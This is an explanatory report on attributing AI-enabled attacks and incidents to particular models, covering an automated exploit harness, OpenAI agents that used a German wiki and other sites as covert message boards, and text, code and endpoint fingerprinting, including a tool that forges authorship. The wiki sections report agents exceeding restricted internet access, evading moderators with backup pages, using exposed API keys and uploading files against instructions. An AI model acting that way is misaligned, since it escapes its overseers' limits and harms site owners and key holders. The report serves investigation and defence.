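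The named models are probably not a fair sample either. The ledger's five entries for February 2024 all concern state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, and all come from a joint announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft. A provider that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds will appear in the ledger more often than one that does neither, so the number of times each model is named is not a reliable guide to which ones criminals prefer.

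Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from only one, and the ledger's compilers know of the other 31 only through an incident database. The compilers also warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. Cases where AI carried out some of the attack itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in the first part of 2026, but some of that rise may reflect investigators learning what to look for.

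### Google's exploit_agent report

In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google's analysts recovered a harness they called exploit_agent, which linked several AI agents. When a software company published a security fix, the agents compared the old and new code to find the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and ran the program against targets that had not yet installed the fix. Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion.

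The evidence for the first claim, that AI took part, was strong because investigators had the system itself. They could also tell that it used both frontier models, the most capable available, and models running on local machines, but this does not establish which model did what. Otto names no model, provider or account. One recovered file included instructions on where to enter API keys, and if investigators obtained the keys themselves, providers could trace them to accounts.

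The attackers' staging server, a machine for holding tools and stolen files, contained victims' data that pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. For at least some targets, this supports the sixth claim, that the system caused harm.

Google's evidence of who was behind the attack was the Russian-language comments in the code, including the instruction to put API keys in the file and not in a chat. An AI assistant usually writes comments in the language of the request, so these may show only which language somebody used when asking for the code. The attackers could also have copied Russian code or planted the comments, as a Russian-speaking group had earlier planted Arabic text. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking but did not name a group or a state, and the evidence could not have supported much more.

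### The German wiki

DSEWiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late August 2026, researchers discovered that AI agents had been using it as a message board. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They attributed about 18,000 posts to OpenAI's agents.

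The researchers searched for stray agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to write to, and its list included early wikis (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). The site's moderators had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They also published their data, so anyone could check what the agents had written and when.

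Willison's timeline starts with test edits on another wiki on 11 May. Agents began posting links on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed some of them on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They appeared to be working on timed research questions and were leaving one another the answers. When one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it created a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July.

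The researchers had only the agents' posts and some traffic records, while OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the attribution to OpenAI was one of several educated guesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, quotes the researchers calling their account of events a "best-guess understanding".

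### Testing the evidence against other explanations

Four explanations could account for the posts. OpenAI might have been running the agents itself, as the researchers believed, or an outside customer might have been running them on OpenAI's models. The agents might have used another developer's models, or somebody might have staged the activity to embarrass OpenAI.

**The agents' names.** Ars Technica counts 3,700 names among the agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, including OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. Another company's models might occasionally give themselves such names by mistake, but they would be unlikely to do so on half the accounts. However, a hoaxer could easily have produced these names, and so could a customer's agents running on OpenAI's models. The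 agents also impersonated the site's owners, so they were willing to use false names.

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI often uses. Mowshowitz notes that the agents also used the anonymising network Tor and two other cloud services.

The high share suggests that one operator was responsible for most of the edits, since thousands of unconnected users would probably have used a mixture of cloud services. It helps less in identifying that operator, because anyone can rent a computer from Azure. If OpenAI ran 95% of its agents on Azure and other operators ran 25% of theirs there, the likelihood ratio in favour of OpenAI would be 3.8. That ratio does not grow with the number of edits, because nearly all of them reflect one operator's choice of cloud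 service.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so a customer of that service could have produced both the names and the addresses. Having both pieces of evidence is therefore scarcely better than having one for ruling out that explanation.

According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers' evidence includes requests from ChatGPT to fetch web pages. A program that requests a page usually sends a label identifying itself, but any program can copy another's label. OpenAI has a more secure method for at least one product, ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for its users. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, the product signs its requests cryptographically, and websites can check the signature against a published key. Willison recorded one of these signed requests on his own site.

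A valid signature would rule out an impostor but not an ordinary customer, because Cloudflare lists ChatGPT agent among the bots that end users can control. Anyone who found the wiki and asked ChatGPT about it might have caused similar traffic. Requests that arrived at the same moments as the agents' edits would be better evidence than a total count for the whole period.

The wiki received visits from IP addresses belonging to OpenAI on 21 and 22 June. IP addresses are much harder to fake than names or labels, because a web server sends its reply to the address given in the request, so someone faking the address would not normally receive it. To arrange the visits, a hoaxer would have needed access to OpenAI's network or a way of attracting the company's attention.

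The visits show that a person or program at OpenAI looked at the wiki, but they don't show that OpenAI was running the agents. A company web crawler might have visited automatically, or employees might have looked after hearing that strange agents were using OpenAI's name.

The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, just after the visits. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The timing is some evidence for that, but the agents might instead have finished their questions. The burst of edits in July also shows that any shutdown was incomplete or temporary.

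The visits and the stop together make a hoax or another developer's models much less likely. They don't help much in telling whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running the agents. If OpenAI had noticed a customer's agents misusing the wiki, its staff might have looked at the site and then closed the customer's account, which would leave the same pattern in the logs.

The content of the posts suggests that a developer was training or testing a model. Thousands of agents were working through a shared set of timed questions in an environment that limited their internet access. An outside company could have run such an exercise, but few would have had a reason to do it on that scale. Two sources familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's. Many government attributions likewise rely on human sources to fill gaps in the technical evidence.

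The notes the agents left for each other are weak evidence of which model they ran, because other companies' models have done the same. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents mostly running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used a public code repository as a shared message board, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The wiki seems unlikely to have been a hoax. A hoaxer would presumably have wanted people to notice it, but nobody drew attention to it for more than two months after the main activity stopped, until researchers found it through their own search. A hoax was worth considering because OpenAI has enemies who spread false stories about it. For example, OpenAI has described a network of probably fake accounts, connected to an influence operation of Chinese origin, that falsely claimed somebody had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

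Together, the public traces made it very likely that OpenAI's models had written most of the posts, and likely that OpenAI had also deployed the models. They could not establish which model version was responsible.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It soon confirmed that the agents were its own. On 5 September it published a longer statement about the "wiki incident" in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the full statement.

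In its statement, OpenAI identified itself as the deployer as well as the developer, which settled the question that the outside evidence had left most open. A company has little reason to admit falsely to such an incident, and OpenAI had records that nobody else could see. But it did not name the model or the other websites, or say how many of the 18,000 posts its agents had written.

It also did not say when OpenAI learned of the activity. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks, and the visits in June suggest that someone at the company may have known earlier. OpenAI explained that it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment (AI systems pursuing unintended goals) that it had already published. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within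 weeks*, stresses that the incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, although both involved OpenAI's agents and a shared message board.

### The further websites

Within hours of the report's publication, others began searching for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September an online group he belonged to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The original researchers had added ten previously undisclosed sites to their report.

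Nolan (2026) describes several of these traces in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected API keys left exposed online and used them to get public crime figures from an FBI website. Some of the evidence came from Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one of its news pages tens of thousands of times, and those requests left their FBI queries and somebody's key in a log that anyone could read. An investigator who had only the FBI's records might have blamed the owners of the keys.

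The new sites are harder to attribute than DSEWiki. Axios notes that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts and that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. Volunteers can read the messages but cannot tell who was running the agents, and Axios reports that they have not traced most of the new sites to any company.

Volunteers who search for phrases from the first wiki will find sites that resemble it and miss agents that wrote differently, so the resemblance is partly a result of the search. It is still evidence, because sites would rarely share an unusual name or answer the same obscure question by chance.

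Publishing the data helped others check the attribution, but it also gave hoaxers names and phrases to copy. Posts from before 4 September are therefore better evidence than later ones, provided that the website's operator recorded the dates and the poster could not change them. The edits to the chemistry wiki are dated May to July, which is early enough, but that alone does not show that the dates are reliable.

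Axios reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, although OpenAI's statement referred to "several internet sites" without naming them. On 17 September the company published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six new incidents. In one of them, agents told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites so that other agents could read them (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This resembles what volunteers found on the text-sharing sites, but the resemblance does not show that the incident was the same.

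OpenAI could match the sites to its own records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed after the Hugging Face intrusion, alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the sites they have found belong to those incidents, or how many incidents they have missed.

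## Identifying a model from the text it writes

The volunteers who looked for more of OpenAI's agents often found only messages. With no key, account or address to follow, an investigator can only try to identify the model from the wording. In laboratory tests, a good classifier given a few hundred words and a short list of candidates picks the right model more than 95% of the time. It does much worse when the true source may not be on the list. In September 2026, researchers also showed that a small program can rewrite a text so that classifiers usually attribute it to a model the forger has chosen.

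### Where the habits come from

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or part of a word, from many options, each with its own probability. Two models may both open answers with "Certainly", but one may do it fifty times as often. One such choice is weak evidence of which model wrote a text, but over several hundred words, many small differences add up to a recognisable style.

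*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared five chat systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Phrases such as "certainly", "overall" and "such as" were characteristic of GPT-4o's answers, while Claude's more often contained "according to" and "based on". Claude also used very common words like "the" and "of" less than the others. GPT-4o tended to put key points in bold under headings, while Claude kept to plain lists.

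Much of this style seems to come from late in training, when a developer trains a model on examples of good answers. Sun and colleagues trained two different models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained two copies of a third model, Qwen, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Because a model picks up the style of its training examples, a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can lead an investigator to the wrong company.

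The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words matter much less, so an investigator loses little by not knowing them. A classifier trying to tell which of two such settings had produced a Llama answer was right at most 59.6% of the time.

### How a classifier learns them

Building a classifier takes four steps:

1. Collect texts from every candidate model. Sun and colleagues gave all five systems the same prompts, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising topics. They took 11,000 answers from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.
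2. Turn each text into numbers. The simplest way is to count words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that few texts contain. Another is to have a neural network produce an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
3. Train the classifier by adjusting its internal weights until the true source usually gets the highest score.
4. Score the unknown text.

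In the last step, the classifier computes a score s(k) for each candidate k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(N))]

If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities add up to 100% even if a fourth model or a person wrote the text, and one of the three candidates may still get 99%.

Sun and colleagues' best classifier, which used embeddings, was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple one that counted words and phrases was right 85.5% of the time. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

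| What remained of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice provides most of the evidence for identifying a model, and word order adds little. Formatting alone can also help identify a model, but it often disappears when somebody pastes an answer into an email.

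The results for paraphrases and translations overstate the accuracy an investigator can expect, because the researchers trained each classifier on thousands of examples altered in the same way as the test texts. An investigator with a suspicious letter normally doesn't know whether anyone rewrote it, or what tool they used.

### Length, rewriting and close relatives

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) tested attribution in stages of increasing difficulty. The study gave the same 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Its classifier combined layout, statistics on grammar and vocabulary, the words themselves, and embeddings. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

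That is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but Modarres and colleagues had more candidates, a simpler classifier and only about 640 training texts per model. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that models have become more alike.

Cutting the opening and closing words of each answer and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced the accuracy of identification to 67.0%. Having another model paraphrase the whole answer reduced it to 71.9%, and doing both reduced it to 55.9%. A classifier that used only layout lost the most accuracy, falling from 52.4% to 23.1%.

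Accuracy was much lower on short texts. Among answers of at least 400 words that had gone through both treatments, it was about 50% on the full text, about 22% on the first 50 words and about 27% on the last 50. Many phishing emails are not much longer than 50 words.

The type of task made as much difference as the length. On a new set of prompts, the classifier was right 95.3% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 35.9% of the time when the prompt supplied a passage to rewrite and 39.4% when it supplied notes to combine. These last two tasks leave a model fewer choices. If a fraudster pastes in a genuine bank letter and asks for a new version, the model may be hard to identify from the result, even if nobody edits it afterwards.

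Investigators need reference texts in the same language as the evidence. A classifier trained and tested on Persian answers was right 86.4% of the time, but one trained on English answers and tested on Persian ones was right only 34.8% of the time.

Related models were usually harder to separate. In pairwise tests between Llama models, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%. Distilled models were easier to tell from their teachers, with accuracy of 75% and 78% for two pairs and 99.6% for a third. These results can be consistent with those of Ko and colleagues, whose method traced every distilled model to its teacher. A distilled model may resemble its teacher more than any other candidate and still differ from it in ways a classifier can learn, if the classifier was trained on examples from both.

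Lightly fine-tuned models are the hardest to identify from their text. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and varied the strength of the change. Averaged over all strengths, word choice distinguished the altered Llama models from the original about 60% of the time and the altered Qwen models about 70% of the time. Llama models altered at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable from each other.

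### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

Nearly all these figures come from tests in which the true source was among the candidates. Sun and colleagues removed it by training classifiers on text from five models and testing them on text from a sixth. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The one trained without DeepSeek attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained heavily on machine-written text. An investigator who had left Grok off the list of candidates would have seen a strong and consistent match with the wrong company's model.

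Adding an "unknown" option reduces this risk, but nobody can set its threshold reliably for models they have never seen. The list also goes out of date whenever a developer releases a new version, as Ko and colleagues' results showed.

Investigators usually don't know the system prompt either, which is the deployer's standing instructions to the model. An insurer may tell its chatbot to answer in two short paragraphs without lists, and a fraudster may ask for spelling mistakes. Simple instructions like these have a limited effect on accuracy if the classifier was trained on texts written under them. When Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models for plain text without formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Accuracy could fall further with an instruction that wasn't covered in training.

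In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed stored answers from five deployed products, including GPT-5.2, Grok and the search service Perplexity, to questions about gifts, brands and company reputations. A classifier given the first 800 characters of an answer identified the right product 97.8% of the time. With only formatting and other simple text statistics, accuracy was still 95.8%.

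Żatuchin then held back one batch of answers collected with different software, with web search switched on and many prompts asking for sources. The classifier recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers but none of Grok's 120, 77 of which it attributed to Perplexity. The batch may also have come from a different version of Grok, so the new software may not be the only cause of the errors. But an investigator would often face a change in both software and model version.

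The Grok result also shows that collecting more text does not always correct a misattribution, since a majority vote on Grok's 120 answers would have attributed them to Perplexity. Classifying each of 600 emails from one campaign and taking the majority result works if the errors are independent. But the emails share a model, a prompt and a harness, and if one of those is unfamiliar to the classifier, it may make the same mistake hundreds of times.

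A classifier's stated confidence can be less reliable when the subject matter changes. In Żatuchin's tests, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points on familiar material and nearly 10 when the subject of the questions changed. Someone who sees a reported probability of 98% cannot tell from that figure which situation applies.

Investigators can still get a useful error rate by running their own test. They would use every plausible model, under several system prompts, to generate texts of the same length, language and purpose as the evidence, then measure how often the classifier errs. If they have recovered the attacker's prompt, they can use that too. Even then, Modarres and colleagues warn against using their method as the only basis for a decision about a person.

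### Computer code

Investigators of cyberattacks recover code more often than prose. Code has to work, which limits how it can be written, but models still differ in how they name things and arrange the steps of a task. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested this on C programs, and its method picked the right model out of five about 95% of the time.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write programs for 250 web-server tasks, ten times each. Their classifier correctly identified which model wrote a program 95.8% of the time among five GPT models and, at best, 88.5% of the time among all 20. When they tested a second classifier on 500 programs written for new tasks, its accuracy among five models fell by only one or two percentage points, so it had not simply memorised the old programs.

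Security companies often point to comments and variable names as signs of AI, but an attacker can remove both automatically. Tihanyi and colleagues shortened every name and found that attribution accuracy among the GPT models fell only from 95.8% to 90.0%. Removing comments and spacing had almost the same effect. The models seem to differ most clearly in how data moves from one part of a program to another. The researchers have not tested deliberate imitation, and they assume that the true source is one of the 20 models.

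*Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences among four models in four programming languages. Attribution is less accurate when there are more candidates. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples from people and 77 models, and tested whether classifiers could identify which of 11 model families had written a sample, or that a person had. They scored the classifiers from 0 to 100, giving every family equal weight and counting both misses and false attributions. The best classifier scored 32.8. The average across all methods was 14.9 for models that had appeared in training and 4.6, about the same as random guessing, for new models from the same families.

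The best classifier recognised 80.7% of the programs by OpenAI's models. But it also attributed 21.7% of the programs by Microsoft's Phi models to OpenAI, slightly more than it correctly attributed to Phi. It often mistook code by Google's Gemini for that of Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Confusing Gemini with Gemma would still lead investigators to the right developer, but could mislead them about whether any provider held logs.

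Orel and colleagues wanted to show how hard the problem is and used standard classifiers with little tuning, so better methods would probably score higher. Their test still resembles an investigation more closely than choosing among five models does. Recovered malware may also mix code from several sources. When a model had rewritten a person's code, the best classifier labelled the result as entirely machine-written 58% of the time.

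### What the impossibility theorem proves

Better classifiers might solve some of these problems, but there may be a limit that no classifier can overcome. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that under realistic conditions nobody can reliably identify a model from its outputs, even with unlimited data.

Gold introduced a framework called identification in the limit in 1967 to study how anyone could learn a language from examples. A "language" here is a set of texts, and a model's language is every text it could produce. A learner sees an endless sequence of texts from one unknown language and guesses after each text which language it is. The sequence must eventually include every text in the language, but an adversary may choose the order. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of texts, its guess is right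 and never changes again. A set of candidate languages is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every candidate and every order.

Cebrian and colleagues consider four cases. The list of candidate models is either finite or infinite, and the models differ either only in what they can write or also in how often they write it.

| Candidate models | Each is a set of possible texts | Each also gives every text a probability |
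|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Not identifiable in general | Not identifiable in general |
| A finite list | Identifiable | Sometimes not identifiable |

Suppose the list of candidate models is infinite, and each model can write only rows of the letter x. One can write up to one x, another up to two, and so on, while one more model can write rows of any length. If the longest row so far has 50 x's, the learner can't tell whether the source has a limit of 50, a limit of 51 or no limit. If it settles on "no limit", it may be wrong because the source's limit might be the longest row so far, but if it never does, it fails when the source has no limit. Fine-tuning could in principle produce such a series, because anyone can narrow a model's range in endlessly many ways. Adding probabilities doesn't help, since the learner sees only which texts appear.

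Identification is easier when the candidates are a finite list of different languages. For each candidate, the learner can pick a few texts that the candidate can produce, chosen so that no narrower candidate can produce all of them. Once those texts have appeared, the learner can safely guess that candidate until a later text rules it out.

The researchers' new result concerns finite lists of models with probabilities, and two models are enough to prove it. Both can write any row of one or more x's, so no row rules either out. Their frequencies differ, however, with the first model writing a single x with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. The adversary can present the rows in order of length, which makes the sequence identical for both models.

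The proof depends on the models having overlapping capabilities, meaning that they can produce the same texts even if they differ in what they usually produce. This is a fair description of large language models, since almost any of them can write almost any sentence with a suitable prompt. An investigator can therefore hardly ever rule out a particular model as the source of an email.

But the theorem rules out only a guarantee of eventually reaching the right answer in whatever order an adversary presents the texts. It also ignores how often each text appears, which every classifier in this section relies on. That makes the setting very unfavourable to defenders in one respect, although Cebrian and colleagues call it the most favourable one because the data never runs out. They acknowledge that if the texts were a random sample of the model's output, the differences might show up over time.

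In their example, half of the first model's rows have an odd number of x's, compared with five-sixths of the second model's. If an investigator collects 20 rows at random and ten have an odd number, that result is about 357 times as probable if the first model wrote them as if the second did. The investigator hasn't ruled out the second model and could be wrong, but 20 rows are enough to provide good evidence. Liu and colleagues likewise describe conclusions from unmarked text as generally probabilistic.

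A real attacker can act somewhat like the adversary in the theorem by generating a hundred versions of an email and sending only those that look least like the model's usual work. The emails that investigators recover are then not a random sample of the model's output. To attribute text probabilistically, investigators need some reason to think that nobody selected or altered it to avoid identification.

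Cebrian and colleagues also estimated how many models an investigator might have to consider. They counted 359 models and 112 datasets released by January 2025 and assumed that someone could fine-tune each open model on any one dataset. That gives more than 30,000 possible models, a number that had doubled about every six months. Most of these probably don't exist, so the count is too high for an ordinary case, but with so many possibilities an investigator can't compile a complete list. Computing power is less of an obstacle for a single case. They roughly estimate that a leading supercomputer could check a text of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) against every known model in a little over a second. But many models are closed, so outsiders can't run that calculation on them.

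### Making a classifier name the wrong model

None of the tests described so far used text altered to frame someone. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such spoofing in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents and trained several kinds of classifier to tell the four apart. On average, the classifiers identified the correct model for 85.9% of the unaltered summaries.

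The researchers then built ForgePrint, a small language model meant to rewrite one model's summary in the style of another without changing its content. They trained it on rewrites that a classifier of their own had attributed to the imitated model. ForgePrint had no access to the classifiers used in the final test, just as a forger would not normally have an investigator's tools.

On news summaries, those classifiers attributed 70.2% of the rewritten texts to the model that ForgePrint was imitating. Across news, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides, they did so for 60.8%. The best earlier method, which prompted a general-purpose model to plan and carry out a change of style, reached 33.1%, and an ordinary paraphrasing program with no target reached 23.0%. Asking one model to write like another is therefore a fairly poor way to frame the second model, but a purpose-built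 tool works well.

The results were similar when the original text came from Gemma, an open-weight model. The researchers trained ForgePrint further on news summaries by Gemma and added Gemma to the list of models the classifiers could choose from. The classifiers attributed 68.3% of the rewritten summaries to the intended commercial model and about 7% to Gemma. This case should worry investigators most, because somebody could run Gemma privately, leave no provider logs and still produce text that seems to come from a company's hosted model.

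ForgePrint imitated Claude successfully 39.7% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three targets. Its success with Claude ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news. Investigators can't rely much on the lower rates, because a forger can test the rewrites in advance and choose a target and type of text that work.

The study covers only summaries, which are short and closely tied to a source document, so its success rates may not hold for phishing emails or malware. It does show that high accuracy on honest texts is not evidence of resistance to forgery. If a forger was trying to frame GPT, an attribution to GPT is weak evidence against it. Using Yuan and colleagues' average figures, that attribution would be only about 1.4 times more probable for GPT's own text than for a forgery. An attribution to another model does not rule out the true source either, since 85.7% of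 ForgePrint's rewrites were no longer attributed to the model that wrote the original.

Most criminals have no reason to go to this trouble. Someone sending fake invoices wants the money and probably doesn't care which AI company gets the blame. The risk is greater when an incident could embarrass a company or government, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer showed. Those are also the cases where people will most want to know which model was responsible.

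Text alone can justify suspecting a model, but it isn't enough to support an accusation. It is most useful for choosing which two or three providers to approach first, which a classifier can suggest. If one of them finds the same email in its logs, the match in style hardly matters.

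## Testing a suspected model directly

Investigators sometimes have access to the suspected model as well as the text or code it may have written. A fraudster's fake banking chatbot may still be online, or police may have seized a server containing a model's files. Investigators can then choose their own prompts and repeat them hundreds of times. If they have the model's weights (its parameters), they can also calculate how likely the model is to produce a given text.

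These tests can support two findings that are easy to confuse: that an endpoint (an address that answers requests) runs a particular model, and that the model produced the harmful output. Useful evidence of which model an endpoint runs often costs a few cents to get. To show that the model wrote a particular message, investigators usually also need the original prompt and settings.

### Asking chosen questions

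Investigators can't identify a model simply by asking it, because models often misname themselves. For example, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4.

LLMmap treats a model's answers as samples of its behaviour, whether or not they are true. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions. The researchers assembled about 50 questions and searched for an effective combination of eight. The candidates included questions about who created the model, sentences that mixed languages, and harmful requests. Harmful requests work well because models word their refusals differently and a deployer's instructions rarely change the wording.

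The researchers asked 42 model versions the eight questions, each under 75 combinations of instructions, randomness settings and surrounding software. They trained a classifier on the answers. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time on combinations it had not seen when given the answers to all eight questions, and about 90% of the time with three.

That was a closed-set test. A second version of the tool compares the answers with a reference library, so users can add a model without retraining the classifier. This version was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added later. A separate check for models missing from the library was right about 82% of the time.

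Fine-tuned models are harder to identify. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested how well several methods could identify the parent model of each of 22 models from up to 19 candidates. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only five cases, although its designers built it to identify versions, not parents.

Zeng and colleagues' own method identified the correct parent model in all 22 cases. It uses 971 multiple-choice questions, makes 13 small edits to each, and measures how each edit shifts the probabilities of answers A, B, C and D. A model and its parent tend to shift in the same direction. Investigators could calculate these probabilities on a seized server, but a chatbot that returns only text does not reveal them. The true parent was always among the candidates tested, and Zeng and colleagues warn that a high score alone does not prove descent.

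When closely related models are hard to tell apart, a list of possible sources may be more accurate than a single name. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that stops narrowing the list once no remaining candidate is detectably closer to the suspected model than the others.

An operator who expects such questions can also alter the answers. Pasquini and colleagues found that altering the answers to two kinds of question cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, though switching to other kinds of question largely restored it. *Stemma* (2026), a test for derived models, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspected model to evade the test.

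### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing random numbers. When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) bases a test on this bias.

The test has ten tasks, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, in four languages. That makes 40 questions, each of which Bruckner asked most models 30 times. To compare two sets of answers to a question, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

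JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

Here p and q are the frequencies of each answer in the two sets, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets have no answer in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another always outputs 47, each has an entropy of 0 and the mixture has an entropy of 1, so the divergence is 1.

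Averaged over the questions, two samples from the same model typically differed by 0.140, and samples from different models by 0.463. An investigator can set a threshold between these figures and accept an endpoint as the suspected model if their samples differ by less than the threshold. Across 165 models, false matches and false misses each had a rate of 7.3% at the threshold that made the two rates equal. A match is therefore about 13 times as likely if the endpoint runs the suspected model as if it runs another model picked at random from the study. The ratio would probably be lower if the other model were a close relative of the suspected one.

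A smaller test with 16 questions, each asked 15 times, takes 240 queries and costs at most a few cents. Its error rate is 9.5%. The questions look like ordinary traffic and are easy to reword, so an operator would struggle to filter them out.

The test needs a reference sample from a trusted copy of the model, preferably one running on similar software. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of companies hosting the same model, and in ten pairs the results differed enough to fall within the range for different models. He also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, including some flagship chat services, because hidden reasoning can change the answer.

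### A signature in the model's scores

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that these scores obey a geometric constraint that differs from model to model. It comes from the model's last two steps:

1. The model has an internal state x, a list of d numbers. A normalisation step rescales it to a fixed length, x̂ = x/‖x‖, so every possible state lies on the surface of a sphere.
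2. The final layer calculates the scores as W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and W, γ and β are numbers fixed in training. This stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse.

Every list of scores the model produces lies on that ellipse, whatever the prompt. To test a list, a checker reverses the final layer and sees whether the result has length 1. The checker needs the ellipse, but not the prompt or the rest of the model, and the scores for a single token are enough. In tests on four open-weight models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of one model from the last version saved before it.

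To forge the signature without the weights, someone would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that would take about 33.6 million lists of scores, costing more than $16 million at commercial prices. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation would take thousands of years. However, no one has proved that a shortcut is impossible. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can produce valid scores from it, and a forger could save genuine lists of scores from a closed model and string them together so that the top tokens spell out a chosen message.

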